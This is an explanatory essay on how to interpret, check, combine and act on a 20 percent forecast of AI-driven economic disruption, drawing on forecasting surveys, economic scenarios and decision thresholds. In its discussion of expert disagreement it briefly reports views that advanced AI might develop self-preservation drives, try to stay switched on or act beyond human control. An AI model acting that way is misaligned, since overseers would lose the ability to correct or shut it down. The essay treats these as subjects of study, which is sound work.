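# Acting on a 20 percent chance of transformative disruption: how to weigh and communicate uncertain, high-impact change

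## What a 20 percent chance of transformative disruption means

Transformative disruption is change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution that happens within years or a few decades and brings large gains, large losses or both. People who speak of it now most often have artificial intelligence in mind. Some forecasters expect such change soon, and some doubt it will ever come. Many hold a view in between and state it as a probability, such as a 20 percent chance that AI will upend the economy or society by the late 2030s. Someone who gives that estimate thinks the disruption probably won't happen by then, but may still think it likely enough to prepare for. Whether preparing is reasonable depends first on what the 20 percent means.

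### Credence, calibration and expected value

The 20 percent is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. A frequency is the share of past cases in which something happened. If 200 of the 1,000 houses on a flood plain flooded in the last decade, the frequency is 20 percent, and anyone with the records can check it. Nobody can calculate a frequency like this for AI, because the next fifteen years will happen only once. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that, on the strictest frequency view, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Past cases can still inform a credence, but somebody has to choose which ones to include, and the result depends on that set, called the reference class. The same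 entry gives the example of one man's chance of living to 80, which changes depending on whether he is compared with other men, non-smokers or philosophy professors.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's credence by the price she would put on a bet. Imagine a ticket that pays $100 if AI upends the economy by some agreed date, and nothing otherwise. If she would as readily buy the ticket as sell it at $20, her credence is 20 percent, or odds of 4 to 1 against. Her credences that the event will and won't happen must also add up to 100 percent, or someone could trade with her at a guaranteed profit. For example, if she would sell that ticket for $20 and sell another that pays $100 if AI does not upend the economy by then for $70, a buyer could get both for $90 and collect $100 whatever happens, leaving her $10 worse off.

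Real bets are a poor measure of what people believe about the largest events. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. It is hard to tell what his stake revealed about his beliefs, since he could never have collected the money. Smaller upheavals distort bets to a lesser degree, because a $100 payout may be worth much more to the bettor if she has just lost her job. For this reason, some philosophers define a credence as the price a person regards as fair for a bet, whether or not she ever makes it.

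Calibration is the match between stated odds and outcomes. A forecaster who gives 20 percent to each of 50 separate events is well calibrated if about 10 of them happen. If 25 happen, events she gave a 20 percent chance have occurred half the time. A single event can't show how well calibrated she is. If she gives AI a 20 percent chance of upending the economy, the outcome alone won't show whether she was right, so the evidence has to come from her other forecasts. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits this point to the philosopher James Joyce. In a town where it rains one day in five, a man who announces a 20 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. His neighbour, who says 90 percent before every wet day and 10 percent before every dry one, is less well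 calibrated but far more useful.

The last tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A worker might see a 10 percent chance that AI makes her $50,000 richer, a 10 percent chance that it makes her $40,000 poorer, and an 80 percent chance that it leaves her where she is. Her expected gain is $5,000 minus $4,000, or $1,000, although she gains $1,000 in none of the three outcomes. This small average gives little sign of her 20 percent chance of a large change in her circumstances.

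### Four parts of a complete claim

A listener can interpret "a 20 percent chance of transformative disruption" only if the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, the assumed conditions, and whose estimate it is.

A 20 percent chance means little without a date, because the probability can change several times over with the year. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of AI that could automate essentially all the work of scientific and technological progress. His *Forecasting transformative AI* puts it at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The essay also cites an Open Philanthropy report that tried to use as little information about AI as possible. That report's best guess for human-level AI was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

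A probability also depends on the conditions it assumes. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gives his odds on a long list of AI outcomes. One is that the first AIs humans could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts the chance at 50 percent if companies pursue safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives push them, and at 20 percent given the effort they actually make. The difference is his estimate of what the extra effort achieves. Warnings often rest on an unstated assumption that nobody prepares, and the odds attached to such a warning should fall once people start preparing.

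A credence is a particular person's degree of belief, so it can differ from one person to another. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups how likely AI was to surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists averaged 14.0 percent, forecasters with a strong track record 12.6 percent and the general public 18.1 percent. Economists also differed among themselves, with the middle half ranging from 7 to 20 percent.

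Events are the hardest of the four to pin down, because a vague sentence can sound complete. Karger and colleagues observe that debates about AI often fold separate questions into one: what the systems will be able to do, what that will do to the economy, and what governments should do in response. Consider the sentence "AI will upend the economy in the next ten years or so." It could mean any of these:

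1. By the end of 2037, AI systems exist that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs.
2. By the end of 2037, AI systems actually do at least half of knowledge-work jobs.
3. In some year up to 2037, US unemployment averages more than 10 percent while the economy grows by more than 5 percent, assuming that Congress passes no large new jobs programme.

The growth figure in the third claim is meant to exclude ordinary recessions. Each claim needs its own probability, and Alexander's estimates show how far apart these can be. He thinks the first has a 25 percent chance of coming true by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He then estimates the delay between AI that could do the jobs and AI that does half of them, with a 25 percent chance that it is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. If the delay is independent of the arrival date, arrival by 2027 followed by a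 delay of under ten years contributes 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Arrival between 2027 and 2034 followed by a delay of under three years contributes 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. The total is about 19 percent by 2037, which is a minimum because it leaves out some combinations that would also arrive in time. So someone can consistently think the first claim is more likely than not and give the second roughly a one-in-five chance. The third should normally get a lower probability still, because AI could take over half of knowledge work while the people who used to do it found other jobs fairly quickly.

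### How large a change counts

"Transformative" is also used loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some writers compare AI's effects to those of electricity, while others mean something on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" in the larger sense from 2016 and found that most readers took it to mean something smaller. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to far more modest change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the first Industrial Revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

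Economists who adopted the term have mostly kept the comparison but assumed faster change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, with far greater speed and scope. Others define the technology instead of its effects. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI means machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, unaided. This is a much stricter test, since an economy could change beyond recognition without any machine meeting it. The definition at the start of this section covers the change itself, whatever technology causes it.

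### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper quantifies what different degrees of change might look like in the United States. Its model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. Each scenario is a set of assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity on each task, how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them, and how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. By 2030, AI has affected 4 percent of all tasks in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. In the table, "cognitive" workers are those in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

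| United States in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| GDP, percent above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Labour's share of national income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
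| Cognitive wages, percent relative to no AI | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| All other wages, percent relative to no AI | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

Only the extreme scenario, in the last column, is transformative disruption. The substantial scenario would be a major event, but economies have been through changes of that size. Growth would exceed that of the best year of the dot-com boom, and labour's share of income would fall about as much in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. If the extreme scenario's growth rate lasted, income per person would double every five years, compared with every 35 years over the past century.

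The extreme column also shows that large gains and losses can occur together. The economists who issued a joint letter on AI in July 2026 expected this too, and Forbes (2026) quotes them naming both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. GDP is a third higher than it would have been without AI, yet workers as a group earn almost exactly the same, because a 45 percent share of 1.32 is about equal to a 60 percent share of 1. Owners of capital receive the whole increase. Among workers, electricians and nurses do very well, while the total pay of cognitive occupations falls 31 percent below its path without AI. The economy's gain is nearly three times that loss, so a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could in principle fully compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues note that no society has transferred that much in response to technological change.

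Some of these results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In the extreme scenario, average wages rise 9.7 percent under the main assumption about how strongly investors respond to higher returns by supplying new capital, but fall 9.2 percent if they respond only a third as strongly. The model also omits robotics breakthroughs, financial crises and catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible.

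Korinek and colleagues write of their scenarios that "we attach no probabilities to them", so the three columns do not mean a one-in-three chance for each. It is easier to misread Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI, in which around 10 percent reportedly gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. That figure is the share of people who gave such answers, not the chance that the scenario will happen, just as the share of voters who expect a candidate to win is not the candidate's chance of winning.

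### Disruption is not extinction

People often confuse the economic question with the question of whether AI might kill everyone. The slang term "p(doom)" means a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The two questions are easy to confuse when a probability is given without saying what it is a probability of. Alexander's list, for example, gives 20 percent each to AIs that want to eliminate humanity, an AI-made underclass that lasts more than a generation, and a world in 2100 that people today would recognise as utopia.

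The odds differ because getting from economic upheaval to something worse takes further steps, each with its own probability. Karnofsky gave at least a 50 percent chance that transformative AI, if it came, would soon lead to a world in which humans as we know them were no longer the main force. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10 percent, so the chance that it arrives by then and soon leads to such a world is more than 5 percent. That outcome is broader than extinction, since he also counts worlds run by "digital people", minds that exist as software. A catastrophe could also happen without disrupting the labour market first. Alexander thinks it plausible that an AI could become superintelligent inside a laboratory before businesses had put AI in charge of much that matters, in which case there would be no warning in the employment statistics.

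The remedies differ even more. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines how different combinations of faster growth, job displacement and a higher capital share would affect federal debt, and how policy could respond. Governments can manage much of that disruption through taxes, insurance and retraining, and can correct their mistakes later. Those measures would not help against an AI with the goal of eliminating people. The candidate remedies for that danger are research on making AI systems pursue what people intend and international agreements to slow development. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) likewise lists redesigning public finance and deciding how much to invest in AI safety as separate tasks. Slowing development would affect both dangers, but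 even if safety research succeeded, AI could still put millions of people out of work.

Suppose someone has made a complete claim: her own probability is 20 percent that, if governments do nothing new, US growth will exceed 15 percent in some year before 2038, with unemployment above 10 percent. Is that estimate any good? What actions does it justify, and how much is worth giving up for them? How should she explain it to people who will hear either a firm prediction or an admission that she doesn't know?

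## Where such a number comes from and how far it can be trusted

Her 20 percent could come from counting similar past events, from a model of how AI will develop, or from her own judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine these sources in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* and conclude that none can support the odds people give for human extinction. Much of their argument also applies to economic disruption, though less strongly.

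### Past cases, models and judgement

The choice of reference class can change the estimated chance of transformative disruption about sixtyfold. For a car insurer, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, it might change the estimate of a driver's risk by only 20 percent or so. The agricultural and industrial revolutions make two events in roughly 10,000 years, which gives a chance of about 0.2 percent for the 12 years from 2026 to 2037. Counting one event in the 260 or so years since the Industrial Revolution began gives nearly 5 percent. A forecaster could also treat AI as a research project that has run since 1956 without reaching its goal, and apply Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never yet happened. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). With 70 years behind and 12 ahead, that is 12 ÷ 83, or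 14 percent.

History doesn't settle which comparison to use. The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who spent 20 years studying forecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement, or a forced change of currency. He thinks such comparisons help even with events that seem to come from nowhere. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics, but they think extinction by AI is much further from anything on record, because we can't learn from animal extinctions or past industrial accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The Industrial Revolution is a closer precedent for economic disruption, but it is only one case.

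A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the chance because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model based on computing power. Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020, projects when developers will have as much computation available as a human brain performs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It reports that Cotra's median date for AGI was about 2050, and that analysts who put newer data into such models get about 2030.

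Such dates depend on estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which differ by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by about four years if the computation used to train the largest models keeps growing about fivefold a year, as it has since 2010. If growth slows to a doubling every two years, the same error moves the date by 20 years. No one has shown that matching the brain's computation is enough to match its abilities. The economic model of Korinek and colleagues takes the pace of AI as given, so the probability of each pace must come from another source.

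In practice, a number like 20 percent comes from judgement. A forecaster may weigh several reference classes, a model or two and what she has seen AI do this year, without being able to say how she combined them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". That is a little unfair to a forecaster with a good record, which is a reason to trust her even if she can't fully explain her reasoning. It is less clear whether anyone has such a record for AI.

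### Current estimates

Most published odds on AI are judgements that researchers have collected in surveys. The best-known is a 5 percent chance of human extinction, from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers published by Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that the question covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity and had no deadline. The median answer among the 1,321 people who responded to it was 5 percent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

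Critics have questioned both the wording and the sample. On the wording, AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that three of the four versions of the question produced a median of 5 percent and the other produced 10 percent. The sample is harder to defend. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests it may be biased towards alarm, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention non-response bias, which would inflate the figures if worried researchers were more likely to reply. The Harvard event shows how strong self-selection can be. People who had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk answered a similar question beforehand, and their mean was 50.5 percent. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced since the survey, but neither seems likely to explain a tripling.

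A researcher who gives a high estimate of extinction risk also may not worry about it most. A team in Britain asked AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words and sorted thousands of replies by hand. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the replies were mostly about more immediate social problems. That is compatible with the 5 percent figure, since someone can believe there is a small chance of extinction and worry more about misinformation.

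Newer estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates under two scenarios for AI in 2030: slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

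The table shows these alongside results from the same institute's late 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report the results, consider it the best exercise of its kind.

| Who answered | Event | Median, percent | Spread or related figures, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5 | Mean 16.2 |
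| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 3 | Middle half 0.25 to 12 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.38 | Middle half from about 0 to 1 |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10 percent of people by 2100, given slow progress | 2 | 0.08 by 2030, 1 by 2050 |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same, given rapid progress | 10 | 1 by 2030, 5 by 2050 |

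To compare the 2026 figures with the others, we have to weight them by the probability of each rate of progress. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent, and slow progress the rest. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 percent, the weighted average is between 3 and 7 percent. This average combines answers from two groups and is only a rough guide, but it is close to the older medians for AI experts.

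Estimates of economic disruption depend even more on which event is being forecast. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave about a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected US growth of only 3.5 percent a year in 2050, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 1 and 7 percent. If the remaining 20 percent is split evenly between higher and lower growth, growth above 7 percent has a 10 percent chance. The economists therefore seem to see about a 1.4 percent chance (0.14 × 0.10) that such AI will arrive and produce at least half the growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

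Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, also distinguish AI's capabilities from its effect on growth. They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a better baseline. They contrast this with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who has said AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent. Someone who gives a 20 percent chance to growth above 15 percent before 2038 is therefore much closer to the heads of AI companies than to most economists. That person may be right, but needs a reason to think businesses will adopt AI far faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

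Even when forecasters answer carefully, a report can give the wrong probability by misreading the question they answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that the world best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The panel's first report described the result as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert could expect 23 percent of her colleagues to choose that scenario while being nearly certain that they would be wrong. *Introducing LEAP* includes a reader's objection to the original wording and a note that the institute changed it.

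### Why the experts disagree

The gaps in the table are too large to be explained by wording. In the 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile of their group gave odds of extinction at least a hundred times as high as a superforecaster at the 25th percentile of theirs. The participants read each other's arguments, and the organisers paid them for persuading others, but few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

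Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts who disagree about one of these beliefs are therefore likely to disagree about the rest, and a single new fact won't make their probability estimates converge.

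The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so concern may lead to familiarity rather than result from it. Only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people he emailed replied, and most of the few safety researchers who did came from a single fellowship.

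Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters of AGI disagree on more specific questions. Some expect today's methods to reach AGI with more computing power, while others think it will take new ideas. Among those who expect AGI soon, some think the economy will need decades to absorb it. Definitions also cause confusion. In the 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two sound nearly equivalent, and part of the 69-year gap may come from how the surveyors framed them.

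### The case against extinction odds in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. They object to governments acting on the results, and their argument has five premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rest on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject.
2. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI to supply a frequency.
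3. No established theory allows anyone to calculate the chance.
4. No forecaster can show from her record that she is good at estimating it.
5. The people who offer estimates are more likely to err upwards than downwards.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of these estimates, and should choose policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify would definitely harm the companies and users who benefit from such models, and nobody can properly explain to them the number used to justify it. They also doubt that officials understand the numbers, citing Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who put the risk at 15 percent and considered that optimistic.

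A thought experiment is meant to support the premise about track records. Two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she reports 1 percent for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The question is how many predictions it would take to be 95 percent sure that F gets the better score.

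The number of events needed to tell F and G apart depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. F and G follow different rules for only 1 event in 100, and F's expected advantage on those events is about 0.01, so her average advantage over all events is around 0.0001. Luck moves the score on a single event by about 0.3, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. That effect falls to 0.0001 after about ten million events and is clearly smaller after about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, F's advantage is around 0.000001, and the number of events needed rises to about a trillion.

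Much of that difficulty comes from how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the contest. Because F and G predict different events, most of the difference in their scores comes from which one happened to get the easier set. If both predicted the same events, that luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. If all the events had true probabilities below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough, because G's forecasts would imply ten occurrences and only about five would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call a habit of overestimating rare events "empirically undetectable". They are still right about extinction, because nobody can assemble a thousand comparable risks and see which ones happen.

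### The same test at 20 percent

The test is far easier at 20 percent. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance to each of 100 independent events should see about 20 of them happen if she is right, and about 10 if the true chance is only 10 percent. If we count 15 or more as a sign that she is right, we will wrongly accept her forecasts about 7 percent of the time when the true chance is 10 percent, and wrongly reject them about 8 percent of the time when it is 20 percent. A hundred resolved forecasts are therefore enough to tell the two apart fairly well, and a busy forecaster can make that many in a year.

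But the forecasts used to check calibration have to be of similar things. There have not been a hundred technologies that might have transformed the economy within 12 years, and waiting for that many new ones would take centuries. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecast of AGI has yet come true or demonstrably failed in a way that would allow a check on calibration. They also cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts' forecasts or from past forecasts that had failed.

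Forecasts about AI in the near future are the obvious substitute, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept them, including forecasts of economic effects. They add that preparing for economic disruption demands less of a government than restricting AI does, so the probability used to justify it doesn't have to convince every reasonable person. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out using a 20 percent chance of disruption to justify measures such as better unemployment insurance.

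Some of these forecasts can now be checked. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, the most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. The least confident quarter gave at most 30 percent. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Moll and Imas point to it as a sign that the predicted explosion in capabilities has begun. For someone who had no idea which group to trust, the result favours the confident one by 81 to 30, about 2.7 to 1. It would take several such results to justify ignoring the other group, and skill at predicting mathematical breakthroughs may not carry over to predicting unemployment.

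A hundred forecasts about AI also contain less information than a hundred about unrelated events. If progress speeds up, many of them will come true together, and a forecaster who happened to be optimistic will look skilled. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes makes 100 forecasts about as informative as nine independent ones.

Finally, forecasters have to agree on what counts as the event. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an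 AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count under the institute's rules because both models had already been released.

### Are the estimates too high?

The premise about upward bias is the weakest of the five. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community. Both claims seem plausible, and the Harvard audience shows how much a self-selected group can differ from other people. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a similar bias among forecasters, many of whom belong to circles that worry about extinction. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38 percent, so even if they were biased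 upward, their estimates were still far below the experts'.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score for pushing estimates up. A forecaster who gives a zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose a figure towards the top of her range. But if she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, she should say about 5 percent, because that is how often the event would happen over many such cases. That figure is near the top of her range on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't biased. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

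A reader commented on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase it. The reader also asked why governments should look for policies that help if the risk is negligible without checking that they also help if it is high. The burden of proof doesn't fully answer these objections. As a principle about who has to justify a law, it can give a government a default policy, but it can't make the risk small. It also doesn't apply to a person deciding whether to save more money in case AI takes her job, because her decision restricts nobody's freedom.

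Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give odds still rely on them. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has made an estimate, but others can't check it and may take it to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. Numbers also let people work out in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives extinction by AI one chance in a million, and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, she can raise her extinction estimate a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, but no further without contradicting her earlier odds. A worried colleague who began at 10 percent for extinction and 80 percent for the attack can go no higher than 12.5 percent, because the colleague already expected the attack.

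Forecasters can also be useful when past cases are few. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure reached 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, while some commentators still insisted there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. One success proves little, and troops massing at a border are better evidence than anyone has about the economy of 2037. But this case does show that a forecast can be informative without being based on a frequency or a formal theory.

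### Combining estimates

Someone who can't tell which forecaster to trust may try to combine their forecasts, but the result depends on the formula. Suppose an official has two advisers, one of whom gives a 2 percent chance of disruption by 2037 and the other 38 percent. The simple average is 20 percent. She could instead take the geometric mean of the odds, which are 49 to 1 against for the first forecast and about 1.63 to 1 against for the second. The square root of 49 × 1.63 is about 8.9, and odds of 8.9 to 1 against are a probability of about 10 percent.

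The simple average makes sense if the official thinks one adviser understands the situation but has no idea which. She then gives equal weight to 2 percent and 38 percent, which makes 20 percent overall. The geometric mean of the odds treats new evidence more consistently. If a report is twice as likely to appear when disruption is coming as when it isn't, everyone who reads it should double their odds of disruption. The advisers then move to 3.9 and 55 percent, which average about 29.5 percent. If the official instead averages their original estimates and then doubles her own odds, she gets 33 percent. With the geometric mean, she gets 18 percent in either order.

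With the geometric mean of the odds, one extreme adviser can almost determine the result. If the sceptic says 0.01 percent instead of 2 percent, the simple average falls only from 20 to 19 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 10 percent to 0.8 percent. People often give such tiny figures just because they can't imagine the event, and it would be odd to let them decide the result. Surveys involve a similar choice. Journalists who reported the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 5 percent chance of extinction, while the mean was 16 percent.

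No formula for combining forecasts removes an error that all the forecasters share. Averaging works when some guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this holds for people who read the same essays and know each other's published figures. Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers to find out why forecasters disagree before averaging their estimates. They also warn that an official can learn little from a bare 20 percent about whether anything she does would change it.

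So she should ask her advisers for their reasons, and for their odds under different policies. Perhaps both expect very capable AI by 2030, but the one at 2 percent thinks businesses will take decades to reorganise around it. In that case, she would learn more from figures on how fast companies are handing whole jobs to AI than from a third adviser's guess. If the advisers still disagree widely, she should keep both numbers, since some decision rules for acting on doubtful odds need the whole range.

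## When one chance in five is enough to act

Suppose the official settles on 20 percent. To decide whether to prepare, she also needs to know what preparing would cost and how much loss it would prevent. Farmers, airlines and road crews make the same comparison whenever they hear that rain or ice is possible, and meteorologists have studied for about a century how they should make it.

### The action threshold

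Meteorologists call their method the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces it to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Take the example of a town council deciding whether to grit its roads tonight. Gritting costs C whether or not ice forms. If the council doesn't grit and ice forms, accidents and delays cost L. When the probability of ice is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the council should grit if p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives p > C ÷ L, so C ÷ L is the council's action threshold, the probability above which gritting saves more on average than it costs.

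Richardson lists the thresholds that researchers have worked out for some real users of forecasts:

| Decision | Action threshold, percent |
|---|---|
| How much fuel to load on an aircraft | 1 to 12 |
| Whether to protect an orchard | 2 to 5 |
| Whether to protect raisins while they dry | 3 |
| Whether to grit roads in winter | 12.5 |

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives 10 percent as a typical threshold for people who use weather warnings. All of these users should act on a 20 percent chance, and most of them on much less. But if the chance of bad weather is 5 percent, the raisin grower should cover the fruit and the council should leave its lorries parked. A forecaster who says only "ice" or "no ice" has in effect chosen one threshold for everybody, and Richardson finds that probability forecasts help a much wider range of users.

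Preparing for AI would prevent only part of the loss, so the action threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose disruption would cost a country 100, in any unit, and a programme of preparation would prevent half of that. At a 20 percent chance of disruption, the programme is worth up to 0.2 × 50, or 10. If it costs 5, the threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, and the official should go ahead. If it costs 15, the threshold is 30 percent and she shouldn't. An official who makes the easy mistake of multiplying 20 percent by the full loss of 100 could spend up to twice what the programme is worth. The economists' answers imply a 1.4 percent chance of very capable AI combined with very fast growth, and an official who used that figure would spend no more than 0.7.

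Some measures do good even if the disruption never comes. Call that benefit B and the loss prevented S. The official should prepare if p × S + B is greater than C, so the threshold for p is (C − B) ÷ S. Suppose a faster system for paying unemployment benefits costs 12 and prevents a loss of 50 if AI disrupts the economy. The threshold is then 24 percent, and a 20 percent chance isn't enough. But if the system is also worth 4 in ordinary recessions, the threshold falls to 16 percent and the official should build it. If B is larger than C, she should build it however unlikely she thinks the disruption is.

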